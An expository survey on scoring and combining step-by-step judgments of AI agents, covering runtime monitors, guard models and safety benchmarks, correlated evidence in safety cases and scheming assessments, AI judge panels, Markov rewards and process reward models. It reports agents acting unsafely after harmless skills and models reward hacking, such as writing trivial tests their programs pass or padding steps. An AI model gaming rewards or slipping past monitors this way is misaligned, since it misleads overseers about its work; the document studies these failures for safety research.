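Dhodapkar and Pishori wanted to stop agents several steps before a violation. They ran Claude Sonnet on 40 simulated office and technical tasks and collected 357 trajectories, totaling 2,947 steps. After each step, a set of rules, helped by a smaller model in unclear cases, recorded the most sensitive data the agent had seen so far, the most powerful kind of tool it had used, and whether its latest action could be undone. Further rules converted this record into one of five risk levels, the highest of which was a violation.

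The monitor relies on how often agents moved from each level to each other level in the past. From these frequencies it calculates the probability that an agent at a given level will commit a violation within a certain number of steps. It intervenes if that probability is too high. It uses separate frequencies for each of four types of task.

Dhodapkar and Pishori compared the monitor with Claude Haiku as a judge on 72 trajectories that they had kept out of the calculation:

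| Method | Violations caught | Safe trajectories wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor | 94.7% | 11.8% |
| Judge who sees one step | 52.6% | 38.2% |
| Judge who also sees the three latest actions | 57.9% | 47.1% |

The monitor raised the alarm an average of 3.7 steps before the violation. The judge's results don't show that context is of little use, because its context covered only three actions. The trajectories averaged 8.3 steps, so a file that the agent had read early on could have fallen outside that context.

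The monitor's success may also have little to do with the steps. The agents committed violations in all 100 trajectories on communication tasks and in 80 of the 100 on data handling, but in only 6 of the 157 on system administration and debugging. Somebody who flagged every communication and data-handling trajectory, without looking at any steps, would do about as well as the monitor, catching 180 of the 186 violations (97%) and wrongly flagging 20 of the 171 safe trajectories (12%).

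The labels are doubtful too, because the rules ignore what an email says. An agent that removes every private detail from a summary before sending it gets the same label as one that sends the raw data. Dhodapkar and Pishori acknowledge that this may have inflated the number of violations in communication tasks.

The published rules also treat some harmless sequences of actions as harmful. Suppose an agent sends an innocent email, then reads a password file, then permanently deletes a temporary file. Nothing has leaked, but the rules count this as a violation because the agent has seen credentials, has used the network at some point and has just done something irreversible. This happens because the record keeps the most sensitive data and the most powerful tool, but not the connection between them.

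### Stopping at the right moment

A judge with the full history can still object at the wrong time. *PASTABench* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 1,139 simulated trajectories, all of which lead to some harm. It marks the turn in each trajectory where the first sign of danger appears and the turn where the harm becomes irreversible. In one example, the first sign is a warning that certain files are critical, and the harm becomes irreversible when the agent issues a command to delete them all without confirmation. A monitor should interrupt at or after the first sign but before the turn where the harm becomes irreversible.

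Sixteen models acted as monitors, reading the whole history at each turn and deciding whether to let the agent continue. On average, they interrupted too late in 0.44% of trajectories and too early in 46.61%. The best model, GPT-4o, interrupted at the right time and named the right type of risk in 40.74% of trajectories. It had also been the main labeller of the trajectories, which may have helped it, although a second model and human checkers reviewed the labels. Newer models may well do better.

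Stopping too early does the same damage as forbidding a harmless step, which is one of the two ways a judge without context must fail. The models in this test had the context, but they seem to have reacted partly to alarming words. When Sun and colleagues replaced words such as "transfer", "steam" and "knife" with neutral ones, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly waited in 115 trajectories that it had previously interrupted too soon. Since every trajectory in the test ends in harm, the results do not show how often the models would interrupt an agent whose work was safe throughout.

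Other models overlook context they are given. *Agent Safety from Within* (Jiao and Anderson, 2026) tested guard models, which are language models trained to label text as safe or unsafe, on pairs of trajectories with identical messages and final actions. The only difference was that the unsafe trajectory lacked part of the description of the tool the agent used. Three guard models read the complete trajectories but did no better than chance at rating the unsafe one in each pair as more dangerous.

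The models' internal states did contain the distinction, as they had for incoherent stories. Jiao and Anderson could identify the unsafe trajectory from the guard models' internal states with up to 94% accuracy. They then trained a classifier on the internal states of an ordinary language model. Its F1 averaged 86.2% on six tests, compared with 62.3% for the best guard model. When they left each test out of the training data in turn, the classifier's lead shrank to 4.6 points (65.7% against 61.1%), so it had learned a good deal that was specific to each test.

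### Harmless instructions for an agent

Developers often give agents *skills*, written instructions for common procedures such as uploading a file or completing a purchase. In *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) found that skills with nothing harmful in them can make an agent more dangerous. In one example, somebody asks a household robot to microwave a mobile phone. The robot refuses at first, but after receiving general instructions for household tasks, it puts the phone in the microwave and turns the microwave on.

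The experiment covered five models and three sets of tasks: simulated housework, online tools and general computer use. Skills raised the success rate on harmless requests by 10.3 percentage points on average, and raised the share of harmful requests on which the agent acted unsafely by the same amount. The length of the instructions can't explain the increase in unsafe behavior. Agents acted unsafely on 53.4% of harmful requests with skills that suited the task, 43.4% with randomly chosen skills and 39.1% with unrelated text of the same length.

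The requests in these cases were already harmful, so the harm did not come purely from the combination. A judge could have objected to the request to microwave a phone without knowing about the skills. But someone who approves skills for general use sees only the skills, and the results show that reading a skill on its own does not establish that it is safe.

Checking only the final result would also have missed much of the harm. Without skills, the model Qwen3-30B acted safely on 151 of the harmful requests. With skills, it did something unsafe on 50 of these, but in 24 of the 50 it never completed the harmful task.

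Zhang and colleagues then added a guard that saw the request and all previous steps, and checked each action before the agent carried it out. For Qwen3-30B with skills, the guard reduced the rate of unsafe behaviour from 86.7% to 44.0% in housework, from 30.7% to 6.9% with online tools, and from 66.2% to 20.0% in computer use. It also reduced success on harmless requests by 5.8 points on average. Checks on single steps can therefore prevent a lot of harm when the judge has context, though many unsafe actions still got through in this experiment. Zhang and colleagues did not test a guard without the history, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from seeing the earlier steps rather than the request.

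### Many small contributions

In threshold cases, it may also be hard to say what is wrong with any of the contributions. The philosopher Derek Parfit discusses this problem in "Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics", a chapter of *Reasons and Persons* (1984). One of the mistakes is to assume that if an act is wrong because of its effects, only the effects of that particular act count. Suppose two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed him. Given what the other did, neither made the outcome worse. A judge who scored each shot by the difference it made would give both 0, the same score as a miss. Parfit argues that an act that harms nobody can still be wrong if it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people.

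He makes a similar point about effects too small to notice. A thousand torturers each used to torture one victim by turning a switch a thousand times. No single turn made a noticeable difference, but a thousand turns caused severe pain. Now each torturer presses a button that turns all thousand victims' switches once. The victims suffer as much as before, yet no torturer makes anybody's pain noticeably worse.

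Parfit argues that it is absurd to think the torturers do nothing wrong. Suppose that pain can't get worse unless the victim could notice. Then the pain after each of the thousand turns is no worse than it was just before that turn. If we can chain these comparisons together, severe pain is no worse than mild pain. So either pain can become imperceptibly worse, and each torturer slightly harms a thousand people, or we can't chain the comparisons, and acts that make nobody's pain worse can together make it much worse. In both cases an act with imperceptible effects can be wrong.

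Parfit thought that pain can become imperceptibly worse, but he preferred to explain the wrong by what the torturers do together. He based this preference on a case in which only one torturer comes to work. Natural causes have already put the victims in as much pain as 500 turns of the switch would, and the torturer adds one more turn. Many people think he does nothing wrong, although his act has the same effect as a torturer's act on an ordinary day. If they are right, the wrong on ordinary days must come from belonging to the group.

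Four years later he changed his mind. *What We Together Do* (Parfit, 1988), an unfinished draft, argues that we never need to appeal to what groups do together. Parfit imagines a torturer's nephew who presses the button on a holiday, when the machines are already halfway to their usual setting. He argues that it can't matter morally whether lightning or other torturers put them there, because the effect on the victims is the same. He concludes that the nephew acts wrongly because of the small pains he causes, and that the torturers do too. Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, also denies that each person's act makes no difference in such cases. Philosophers still disagree about this, and Nefsky (2023), in *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance*, discusses the problem in connection with climate change and consumer choices.

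Anyone scoring individual acts needs to know how their effects add up. In his draft, Parfit calls the total effect "purely additive" when each act has the same effect however many other people act. If every press of a button causes the same tiny amount of pain, a judge can score each press accurately and add the scores, as long as the judge doesn't round each one down to zero. In other cases, an act's effect depends on how many other people act. Parfit imagines people pouring pints of water into a cart for wounded men in a desert. Each pint helps until the cart is full, and any more are wasted. A judge who sees one person pouring can't tell whether that pint will help without knowing how full the cart is.

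Rounding small probabilities down to zero can be just as dangerous. Parfit imagines nuclear engineers who ignore any risk of one in a million or less. Suppose each component of a reactor has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe each day. The engineers would approve every component, but a thousand reactors with a thousand such components each would average one catastrophe a day.

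## Combining uncertain judgments: conjunction and correlated evidence

Parfit's engineers went wrong by rounding small risks down to zero. Even engineers who record every risk exactly may be unable to say how likely a catastrophe is, because that also depends on how the failures are correlated. The million components in his example cause an average of one catastrophe a day whatever the correlation. If they fail independently, at least one catastrophe happens on about 63% of days. If they only ever fail all together, a million catastrophes happen on one day in a million and none happen on the other days.

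A judge who checks an AI system's reasoning step by step has the same difficulty. Suppose a proof has 100 steps, and the judge correctly gives each step a 99% chance of being sound. The proof is valid only if every step is sound, and the chance of that depends on how errors cluster:

| How the errors fall | Chance that all 100 steps are sound |
|---|---|
| Every proof has exactly one false step, equally likely to be anywhere | 0% |
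| Each step goes wrong independently | 36.6% |
| The steps form ten blocks of ten, and each block independently stands or falls as a unit | 90.4% |
| One proof in 100 starts from a wrong definition that ruins every step, and the rest are flawless | 99% |

In all four rows, each step has a 99% chance of being sound, and the average number of false steps per proof is one. A judge who wants only that average can add up the steps' probabilities of error and ignore how the errors are correlated. The probability that a whole proof is valid also depends on which errors occur together. The probabilities for the separate steps do not contain that information, so no aggregation rule can recover it from them.

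### The bounds

Let p1, ..., pn be the probabilities that the n steps of a proof are sound. All the steps can be sound only if the least certain one is, so the probability that they all are cannot exceed the smallest of the pi.

For the lower limit, consider the chance that at least one step is false. It is at most

(1 − p1) + ... + (1 − pn),

because this sum counts a proof with one false step once, a proof with two false steps twice, and so on. Subtracting from 1 gives

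max(0, 1 − [(1 − p1) + ... + (1 − pn)]) ≤ P(all sound) ≤ min(p1, ..., pn).

For the 100 steps, the limits are 0 and 0.99. The first and last rows of the table reach these limits, and a mixture of those two kinds of proof can produce any value in between. The product p1 × ... × pn also lies between the limits, but it is guaranteed to be correct only if the errors are independent. Evaluators that multiply step scores assume this independence.

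Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, applied both the product and the lower limit to part of a safety case (a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe). The claim in this part is that if a new kind of AI-enabled cyberattack appeared, the developer would detect it and take the system offline within seven days. That requires detecting the attack in one day, revising the safety case in five and switching the system off in one. With illustrative confidences of 0.6, 0.9 and 0.8 in these three claims, and some further doubt about the assumptions behind them, the product was 0.2 and the lower limit was zero.

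To be 95% confident in the whole argument, the developer would need about 99.3% confidence in each of its seven components, whichever method it used. With confidence that high in each component, the true figure for the whole argument must lie between about 95% and 99.3%, so correlation matters little. But Barrett and colleagues think such confidence would be extremely difficult to reach for claims like these.

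Connections between the claims matter more when confidence is lower. Barrett and colleagues point out that monitoring, revision and shutdown may share a budget and a team, so the three claims are not independent. The lower limit holds however the doubts are related, although they say that it too assumes independence. It is exact when no two of the claims can be false at once.

Both methods also penalise thoroughness. Every extra claim that is less than certain lowers the result, so an argument that states twenty assumptions scores worse than a version that leaves ten of them unstated.

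### The preface paradox

The same problem arises with ordinary beliefs. In *The Paradox of the Preface*, Makinson (1965) imagines an author who believes every statement, s1, s2, ..., sn, in their new book. Because readers have found mistakes in the author's earlier books, the author also believes that at least one of these statements is false, and says so in the preface. These beliefs cannot all be true, yet each seems reasonable.

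If we replace the beliefs with probabilities, the conflict disappears. Suppose the book makes 500 claims, each 99% likely to be true, and errors are independent. The chance that the book has no errors is 0.99^500, or about 0.7%. The author can be 99% sure of each claim and 99.3% sure that at least one is false. The paradox arises only if we treat anything this probable as a plain belief and assume that whoever believes several claims should also believe their conjunction.

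One main response is to give up that last rule. *Logical questions behind the lottery and preface paradoxes* (Makinson, 2012) calls it unreliable when conclusions are uncertain and partly restores it as a "lossy" rule. The lower limit above indicates how much can be lost. If two claims are each 99% likely, their conjunction is at least 98% likely. For ten such claims the lower limit is 90%, and for a hundred it is zero. Under this response, anyone who reasons from many premises has to keep track of how many there are, which people seldom do.

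Makinson's original suggestion was more hesitant. He proposed that each of the author's beliefs is rational but the set of them is not. This implies that the author ought to change some of the beliefs, which Makinson called "perhaps unwelcome", but it doesn't determine which ones.

A fact-checker that approves any claim at least 95% likely to be true would approve all 500 claims in the book, since each is 99% likely to be true. The book could receive this perfect score even if it almost certainly contains a mistake. By rounding each 0.99 up to 1, the fact-checker discards the uncertainty that a later rule would need to combine across claims.

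### The discursive dilemma

A panel of judges can contradict itself even if none of its members does. In *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, List and Pettit (2002) take an example from legal scholarship in which three judges have to decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. Under the law, the defendant is liable if and only if there was a valid contract and the defendant breached it.

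| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Judge 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The court finds the defendant liable if it votes on the two premises and draws the conclusion from the results, but not if it votes directly on liability. The limits for probabilities also apply to votes. When two thirds of the judges accept each premise, the share who accept both can be anything from one third to two thirds. The totals for the premises do not show whether the same judges accepted both.

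With three premises, the share of people who accept all of them can fall to zero. In another of List and Pettit's examples, three workers consider giving up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They agree that this makes sense only if the danger is serious, the guard is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Each worker rejects a different condition, so every condition has a two-to-one majority, but all three workers oppose the plan.

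List and Pettit prove that the problem extends beyond majority voting. Suppose a group has to judge two propositions, their conjunction, and the negation of that conjunction. No voting rule can accept every possible combination of rational individual opinions, treat all members alike and all propositions alike, and always produce collective judgments that are complete and consistent and include whatever follows from them.

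A group therefore has to give something up. It can let one member decide, or it can rely on its members' opinions being similar enough in structure that majority votes never conflict. It can also vote only on the premises, which treats some propositions differently from others and requires the members to agree on which propositions are the premises. Looram and colleagues' panels of AI judges take this last option when they vote on one criterion at a time. An output can then pass even though most of the judges, going by their own marks, would have failed it.

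Neither way of voting is always more accurate. Suppose each of three judges is right about each premise 70% of the time, independently. If the defendant is liable, voting on the premises gives the right verdict 61% of the time and voting on the conclusion 49%. If there was neither a contract nor a breach, the figures are 95% and 98%. Whenever voting on the conclusion finds liability, voting on the premises does too, because a majority that accepts both premises is also a majority for each one. Voting on the conclusion is therefore the more cautious method for a panel deciding whether an AI system meets every condition for release.

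A court can also reach the right verdict for the wrong reason, for example if it clears a defendant because it sees no breach when there was a breach but no contract. Rabinowicz and Bovens (2004), in *Democracy and Argument*, show that voting on premises is clearly better for a group that wants to reach the right verdict for the right reasons. It is usually, but not always, better for a group that cares only about the verdict.

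### Judges who make the same mistakes

Rabinowicz and Bovens base their comparison on Condorcet's jury theorem, by which a majority becomes more reliable as the panel grows if judges err independently and are each right more often than wrong. AI judges do not err independently. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven families a thousand pairs of sentences and asked whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the one most of 100 human annotators had chosen.

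Kohli converted the correlation between the models' errors into a number of effective votes, using the formula

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ),

where k is the number of judges and φ the average correlation between the errors of two judges. With k = 9 and φ = 0.391, the panel had 2.18 effective votes. However many judges with the same average correlation joined the panel, the total could not exceed 1/φ, or about 2.6.

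The panel of nine judges was right 72.0% of the time, hardly better than its best member at 71.8%. Independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with 99.99% if they had been independent. Some of these shared errors may be defensible readings, since the sample deliberately included many pairs on which the annotators disagreed.

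Weighting the votes more cleverly closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges, even when the weighting methods had access to the right answers. Changing the judges may help more. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) found that 32 judges had only about two effective votes on similar tasks. But in panels of five or seven, replacing one or two of the most accurate judges with weaker ones that made different mistakes raised a related measure of diversity by 25% to 56% and slightly improved accuracy.

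### Ten papers that agree

Pieces of research can share mistakes, just as judges can. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) consider a plan in which AI agents do much of the research that determines whether the next generation of agents is safe. The research ends in an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next agent is not scheming (covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective). Bowkis and colleagues argue, by reasoning rather than experiment, that this assessment could be badly overconfident even if no agent sabotages the work and every paper is correct about its own results and their uncertainty.

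In one example, an AI agent writes ten papers, each giving evidence that its successor is not scheming. Together they are strong evidence if they are independent, but they may all be wrong if they rely on the same mistaken theory of how AI agents behave.

Bowkis and colleagues give no figures, so the ones here are illustrative. Suppose each paper reports "safe" with probability 0.9 if the system is safe and 0.3 if it is not. One "safe" report multiplies the odds that the system is safe by 0.9/0.3 = 3, and ten independent ones multiply them by 3^10 = 59,049. Someone who started with even odds would then put the chance that the system is unsafe at about 1 in 59,000.

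Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the papers share a flaw. If they do, each has a 0.9 chance of reporting "safe" even when the system is unsafe. The probability of ten "safe" reports on an unsafe system is then

0.9 × 0.3^10 + 0.1 × 0.9^10 ≈ 0.0349.

For a safe system it is 0.9^10 ≈ 0.3487. The ten papers therefore multiply the odds that the system is safe by only about 10, and someone who started with even odds should still think there is about a 1 in 11 chance that it is unsafe.

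More papers of the same kind would hardly help. One paper multiplies the odds by 2.5, two by 5, three by 7.5 and five by 9.6, but the factor never exceeds 10, however many papers agree. Ten agreeing papers almost rule out the possibility that the system is unsafe and sound research failed to expose it, but they are no evidence against the shared flaw, because flawed papers would agree just as often.

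It is also not enough for each paper's stated reliability to be correct. Allowing for the flaw, a single paper reports "safe" on an unsafe system with probability 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.36. Someone who used this figure but treated the papers as independent would multiply the odds by 2.5^10, or about 9,500. The combined judgment would be wrong by a factor of nearly a thousand even though every local judgment was right.

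Bowkis and colleagues trace correlated uncertainty to three sources. AI agents may share weights, training data and the biases of a reward model. The people who review the research may share blind spots, and different pieces of research may rely on the same methods and assumptions. They expect AI research to be more correlated than human research, partly because many of the researchers could be copies of one model. Kohli found that even models from different companies made many of the same errors, which makes this plausible, though the task was much simpler.

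Comparing papers two at a time may not reveal a connection among three, as with the three sentences about Anna and the ferry. Suppose papers A and B are each sound with probability 0.5, independently, and paper C is sound exactly when A and B are both sound or both flawed. Any two of the papers are independent, but all three are sound with probability 0.25, twice the 0.125 expected if all three were independent.

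A commenter on the team's online summary, *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, objects that people will not trust AI-generated research enough to become overconfident. They will know that some of it is bad and change their minds less, so the main harm will be wasted effort. Many readers may well behave this way, but discounting each paper separately does not reliably prevent overconfidence. A reader who cut each paper's factor from 3 to 1.5 would still multiply the odds by 58 after ten papers, when the right figure is 10, and the error would grow with every further paper.

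### Mapping the dependence

Bowkis and colleagues suggest using Bayesian belief networks, a tool from safety engineering. A Bayesian belief network is a diagram with arrows from causes to whatever depends on them, and a probability for each item given its causes. For the ten papers, arrows would run from the safety of the system and from the shared flaw to every paper. The calculation above needed only four probabilities because the papers had no other connection.

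Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, recommend multiplying confidences only if the claims are independent and using belief networks if they are not. But they consider it "seldom credible" that anyone can obtain all the conditional probabilities a network needs. They also cite a review of twelve earlier methods for calculating confidence in safety arguments, five of which used belief networks. All twelve could produce implausible results. They hope to avoid such results by applying networks only to single steps of an argument and checking the argument's logic separately.

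A network also leaves out any shared flaw that nobody has thought of, and connections can change. If a new agent learned to manipulate its own training, every paper that assumed it could not do so would fail at once. Another commenter compares this with the models that banks used to price bundles of loans before 2008. The models' correlations came from years when house prices only rose, so they were wrong when prices fell. A third commenter has been building a display of the assumptions and data that several projects share, but has not yet found a version useful enough to adopt.

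Fewer, more informative studies would leave fewer connections to model. In the ten-paper example, an eleventh paper with the same possible flaw barely changes the odds, while one that avoids the flaw by using a different method triples them. A study that tested the shared assumption and cut the chance of a flaw from 10% to 1% would help more, raising the ten papers' combined factor from 10 to about 100.

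However, Bowkis and colleagues point out that if an AI agent selects a few key papers, the assessment depends on trusting its selection. They propose instead that an agent periodically write a few new papers that capture the findings of a large body of research. A separate agent would read only the new papers and try to predict the conclusions of the originals, and its success would measure how good the new papers were. Because there would be so few new papers, people could check them more carefully. But if the original papers share a flaw, the new ones may reproduce it, so even perfect predictions would not show that the conclusions were true.

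Oversight methods that split a question into parts and recombine the answers face the same problem when the answers are correlated probabilities. Bowkis and colleagues think existing methods do not solve it. They suggest testing how well AI agents predict correlated events, since the outcomes would show whether the agents had combined the evidence correctly.

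## Scoring the steps of a reasoning chain or an agent's trajectory

Reinforcement learning has a standard rule for combining the scores of separate steps, and the rule is a sum. At each step, an agent in some state s takes an action a and receives a reward R(s, a). The value of the trajectory, called its *return*, is

G = R(s0, a0) + γ·R(s1, a1) + γ²·R(s2, a2) + ...,

where the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Training looks for a policy, a way of choosing an action in each state, with the highest average return. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, set out this framework and ask what it can express. A reward is *Markovian*, or simply Markov, if it depends only on the current state and action and not on what the agent did before.

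### Two orders that no sum can single out

Suppose a company wants an assistant to contact a customer twice, once by email and once by phone, in either order. Let r1 be the reward for the first contact and r2 the discounted reward for the second. If both orders are to earn the highest possible return, M, then

r1(email) + r2(phone) = M and r1(phone) + r2(email) = M.

Adding the equations and regrouping gives

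[r1(email) + r2(email)] + [r1(phone) + r2(phone)] = 2M.

Neither bracket can exceed M, the highest return, so both must equal M. Two emails or two phone calls therefore get the same return as one of each, and all four combinations tie. Two interacting steps cause the same problem for a sum as two interacting attributes. A sum can't score both good combinations even slightly above both bad ones, because the scores of each pair add up to the same total.

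Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, use the same pattern in an example with two states and two actions, where the agent should choose a different action in each state. They consider tasks defined as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies or a ranking of trajectories, and prove that each kind includes tasks no Markov reward can express. In another example, an agent on a grid may move in any direction but must always keep to the same one. Its position alone doesn't show which direction it has been moving in.

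They also provide an algorithm that determines, for any finite environment, whether a suitable reward exists, and constructs one if it does. They tested it on randomly chosen sets of acceptable policies in small environments. Under nearly all the conditions they tested, some sets could not be expressed by any reward. The share of sets that a reward could express fell as the acceptable policies differed more from one another.

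Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, state exactly which preferences a sum of Markov rewards can represent. They consider preferences between lotteries over histories, where a history is a sequence of observations and actions. The preferences must meet five conditions:

1. *Completeness*: for any two lotteries, the judge prefers one or is indifferent.
2. *Transitivity*: if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
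3. *Independence*: mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, does not change which is better.
4. *Continuity*: if B ranks between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
5. *Temporal γ-indifference*: putting the same step t in front of two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by γ(t), a number from 0 to 1.

The first four conditions guarantee a utility function u for complete histories. Adding the fifth guarantees a Markov reward r with

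u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t)·u(h),

and no preferences that violate any of the five have such a reward. The company's preferences violate the fifth. After an email the company prefers a phone call, and after a phone call it prefers an email. Multiplying a preference by γ(t) can weaken it or cancel it, but cannot reverse it.

### Adding memory

The usual fix is to add memory to the state. If the state at the second contact includes the first, a reward of 1 for "phone after email" or "email after phone", and 0 otherwise, expresses the task perfectly. Bowling and colleagues point out that the first four conditions are enough if the reward for a step can depend on the entire history. One can define that reward as the utility of the history with the step minus the utility without it. The intermediate utilities then cancel when the rewards are added up, as the toxicity ratings did when Wu and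 colleagues trained GPT-2.

However, the score for the second contact is now a verdict on both contacts. To say how much a step improves the entire history, a judge must already be able to evaluate entire histories, so adding up the step scores saves the judge no work. The memory can also become very large. With two possible actions at each of ten steps, 512 different histories can precede the last step. Sometimes a small memory is enough, such as a note of whether an agent has read a password, but somebody has to know in advance what to record.

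Skalse and Abate found a similar limit for agents with several goals. Suppose a developer scores helpfulness and safety separately and wants the policy that maximizes the lower of the two totals. The best next action may then depend on which total is lower so far. No single Markov reward can rank policies this way unless the same total is always the lower one. In general, one reward can replace several only if the developer's ranking corresponds to a weighted sum of those rewards.

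### Sum, product, minimum and last step

Developers train a *process reward model* to score each step of a chain of reasoning or action. To choose the best of several attempts at a task, they have to combine its step scores into one number per attempt. *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (2026), on agents that analyse data, describes a sum or a mean as typical. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* follows earlier papers in using the product for some process reward models and the minimum for others.

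The choice can reverse a ranking. Compare a steady chain of ten steps that each score 0.9 with an uneven chain in which nine steps score 0.99 and one scores 0.2:

| Rule | Steady chain | Uneven chain |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 9.0 | 9.11 |
| Mean | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Product | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| Minimum | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Last step | 0.9 | 0.99, or 0.2 if the weak step comes last |

If each score is the probability that a step is correct, the sum is the expected number of correct steps. That is a sensible measure for ten separate errands but not for a proof. The product and the minimum correctly rank the steady chain higher when the task is a proof.

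The product and the minimum don't always rank chains the same way. If the weak step scored 0.8 instead of 0.2, the uneven chain's product would be 0.73, well above the steady chain's 0.35, but its minimum would still be lower. Which ranking is right depends on how the errors are correlated, as does the validity of the 100-step proofs in the previous section.

A judge can make the product of the step scores equal the probability that every step is correct by scoring each step assuming all earlier steps are correct. If the only possible error is a wrong definition in the first step, with a probability of 1%, the first step gets 0.99 and every other step gets 1. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the logarithm of each step's probability of being correct as that step's reward. The undiscounted sum of these rewards ranks chains in the same order as the product, so ordinary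 training software can use the product while still adding rewards as usual.

The last-step rule suits scores that predict whether the final answer will be correct. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) defines a step's score as the probability that the solution so far will lead to a correct final answer. The score after the last step is an estimate for the finished solution, and it replaces the earlier forecasts. Adding the forecasts would count the same prospect of success many times. The book's formula does add them, but it multiplies the score of step k out of K by γ^(K−k), so the smaller γ is, the closer the total comes to the last score alone. If only the last score counts, a chain can reach the right answer through mistaken steps without being penalized for them.

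A sum of positive scores also rises with every extra step. Twenty mediocre steps at 0.5 add up to 10, more than either chain in the table. A model could also raise the steady chain's total to 13.5 by adding five sentences that restate the question and score 0.9 each. To discourage such padding, *SCI-PRM* (2026), a process reward model for scientific reasoning, subtracts a fixed penalty λ for each step, so a step raises the total only if it scores more than λ. The penalty doesn't change how the uneven chain compares with the steady one, because both have ten steps and lose 10λ.

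When step scores are probabilities, adding a step can't raise their product or minimum, so padding doesn't improve the overall score under either rule. But leaving out a step can't lower the score either.

### Training on the worst step

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, tested the sum and the minimum in training. They trained a process reward model on human labels for the steps of mathematical solutions, then used its scores to train three small language models on about 8,000 mathematics problems. Their method, PURE, changes how much credit each step gets. In ordinary training, a step gets credit for the sum of the rewards from that step onwards. In PURE, if w is the worst step, step t gets

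- min(rt, ..., rn) if t ≤ w,
- 0 if t > w.

Steps after the worst one get nothing because they can no longer affect the minimum. In practice, the program multiplies each reward ri by a weight proportional to exp(−ri/T), where T is a small positive number, and then adds the results. Nearly all the weight falls on the lowest reward. The training software still computes a sum, but each term now depends on the scores of all the other steps.

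For example, in one solution from the training data, the model spent three steps introducing its approach and six working it out, and got a wrong result. Under the sum, the three introductory steps got credit of 2.54, 1.57 and 0.82, and all six later steps got negative credit, so training made the introduction more likely and the working less likely. Under the minimum, all nine steps got negative credit, and the first wrong step got the lowest.

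With the sum, training collapsed after 25 updates, as the model learned to produce what Cheng and colleagues call "only thinking, not solving". By update 80, its average score on five mathematics tests had fallen from 39.5% before training to around 30%. Adding some rewards for correct final answers did not prevent the collapse. With the minimum, training remained stable for more than 200 updates and reached a given accuracy in about 30% as many updates as training on final answers alone.

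The table gives average percentage scores on the five tests. The last column is for training in which the program could check the final answer for a tenth of the problems and had only step scores for the rest.

| Model | Before training | Step scores (minimum) | Final answers | Step scores and 10% of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 45.6 | 43.8 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 48.3 | 48.3 | 53.3 |
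| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.3 | 40.6 | 43.3 |

Cheng and colleagues report an average of 49.3 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B with step scores, but the five results they list average 48.3. The mixture did best for all three models, but for Qwen2.5-Math-7B nearly all of its lead came from one competition, AMC23, where the mixture scored 82.5% and either kind of reward alone scored 60%. The scores come from the best version of the model saved during each run, so they don't show what happened if training went on too long.

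### What the minimum leaves out

When training used step scores alone, taking their minimum only delayed the failure. At update 270, the model began to answer problems with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing. The process reward model scores each step without information about whether another will follow, so it had no basis for penalizing a remark like "Thank you". This was lost information, because none of the scores recorded that the solution was missing. Checking a tenth of the final answers supplied that information.

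A model can also change what counts as a step. In one variant, the program compared each step's reward with the average reward of steps in other answers, which disadvantaged answers with many steps. The model learned to write its whole answer as a single step, so the process reward model had no separate steps to score.

A solution can be poor even when its steps and answer are correct. In another run, Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the step scores and kept the answer checks. After about 360 updates, the model began to produce long, repetitive solutions that the answer checker accepted, and training collapsed within five more updates.

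The minimum also doesn't reflect the number of bad steps. A chain with one step scored 0.2 gets the same result as a chain of ten such steps. If a model makes a mistake and then corrects it, the mistake's low score still determines the result. This is a serious disadvantage for agents, which often have to try things to find out what works.

### Plans whose steps all look acceptable

In the hospital reports and the leaked passwords, harmless-looking parts combined badly without anyone necessarily intending it. Training on a sum of step rewards can make an agent seek out such combinations. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) calls this *multi-step reward hacking*. The agent gets a high return by following an undesired strategy, and at least two of its steps are necessary for that return but not sufficient on their own.

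In one of their experiments, a language model turned a request for a program into test cases and then wrote the program. An AI judge scored the tests on validity and correctness, and the program's score depended on how many of them it passed. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model to write correct but trivial tests, such as tests that all had the same right output, and then a program that passed them without solving the problem. Both steps scored well, but the programs did badly on separate, high-quality tests. This too is a case of lost information, because a model that wrote thorough tests and a good program could have received the same two scores.

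MONA, which stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, leaves the scores as they are and changes which actions they influence. The training algorithm adjusts each action to increase only

(immediate reward) + (overseer's approval),

and ignores the rewards for later steps. The model then has nothing to gain from writing tests that will make its own next step easy. With exactly the same scores as before, it got a lower measured return but wrote better programs.

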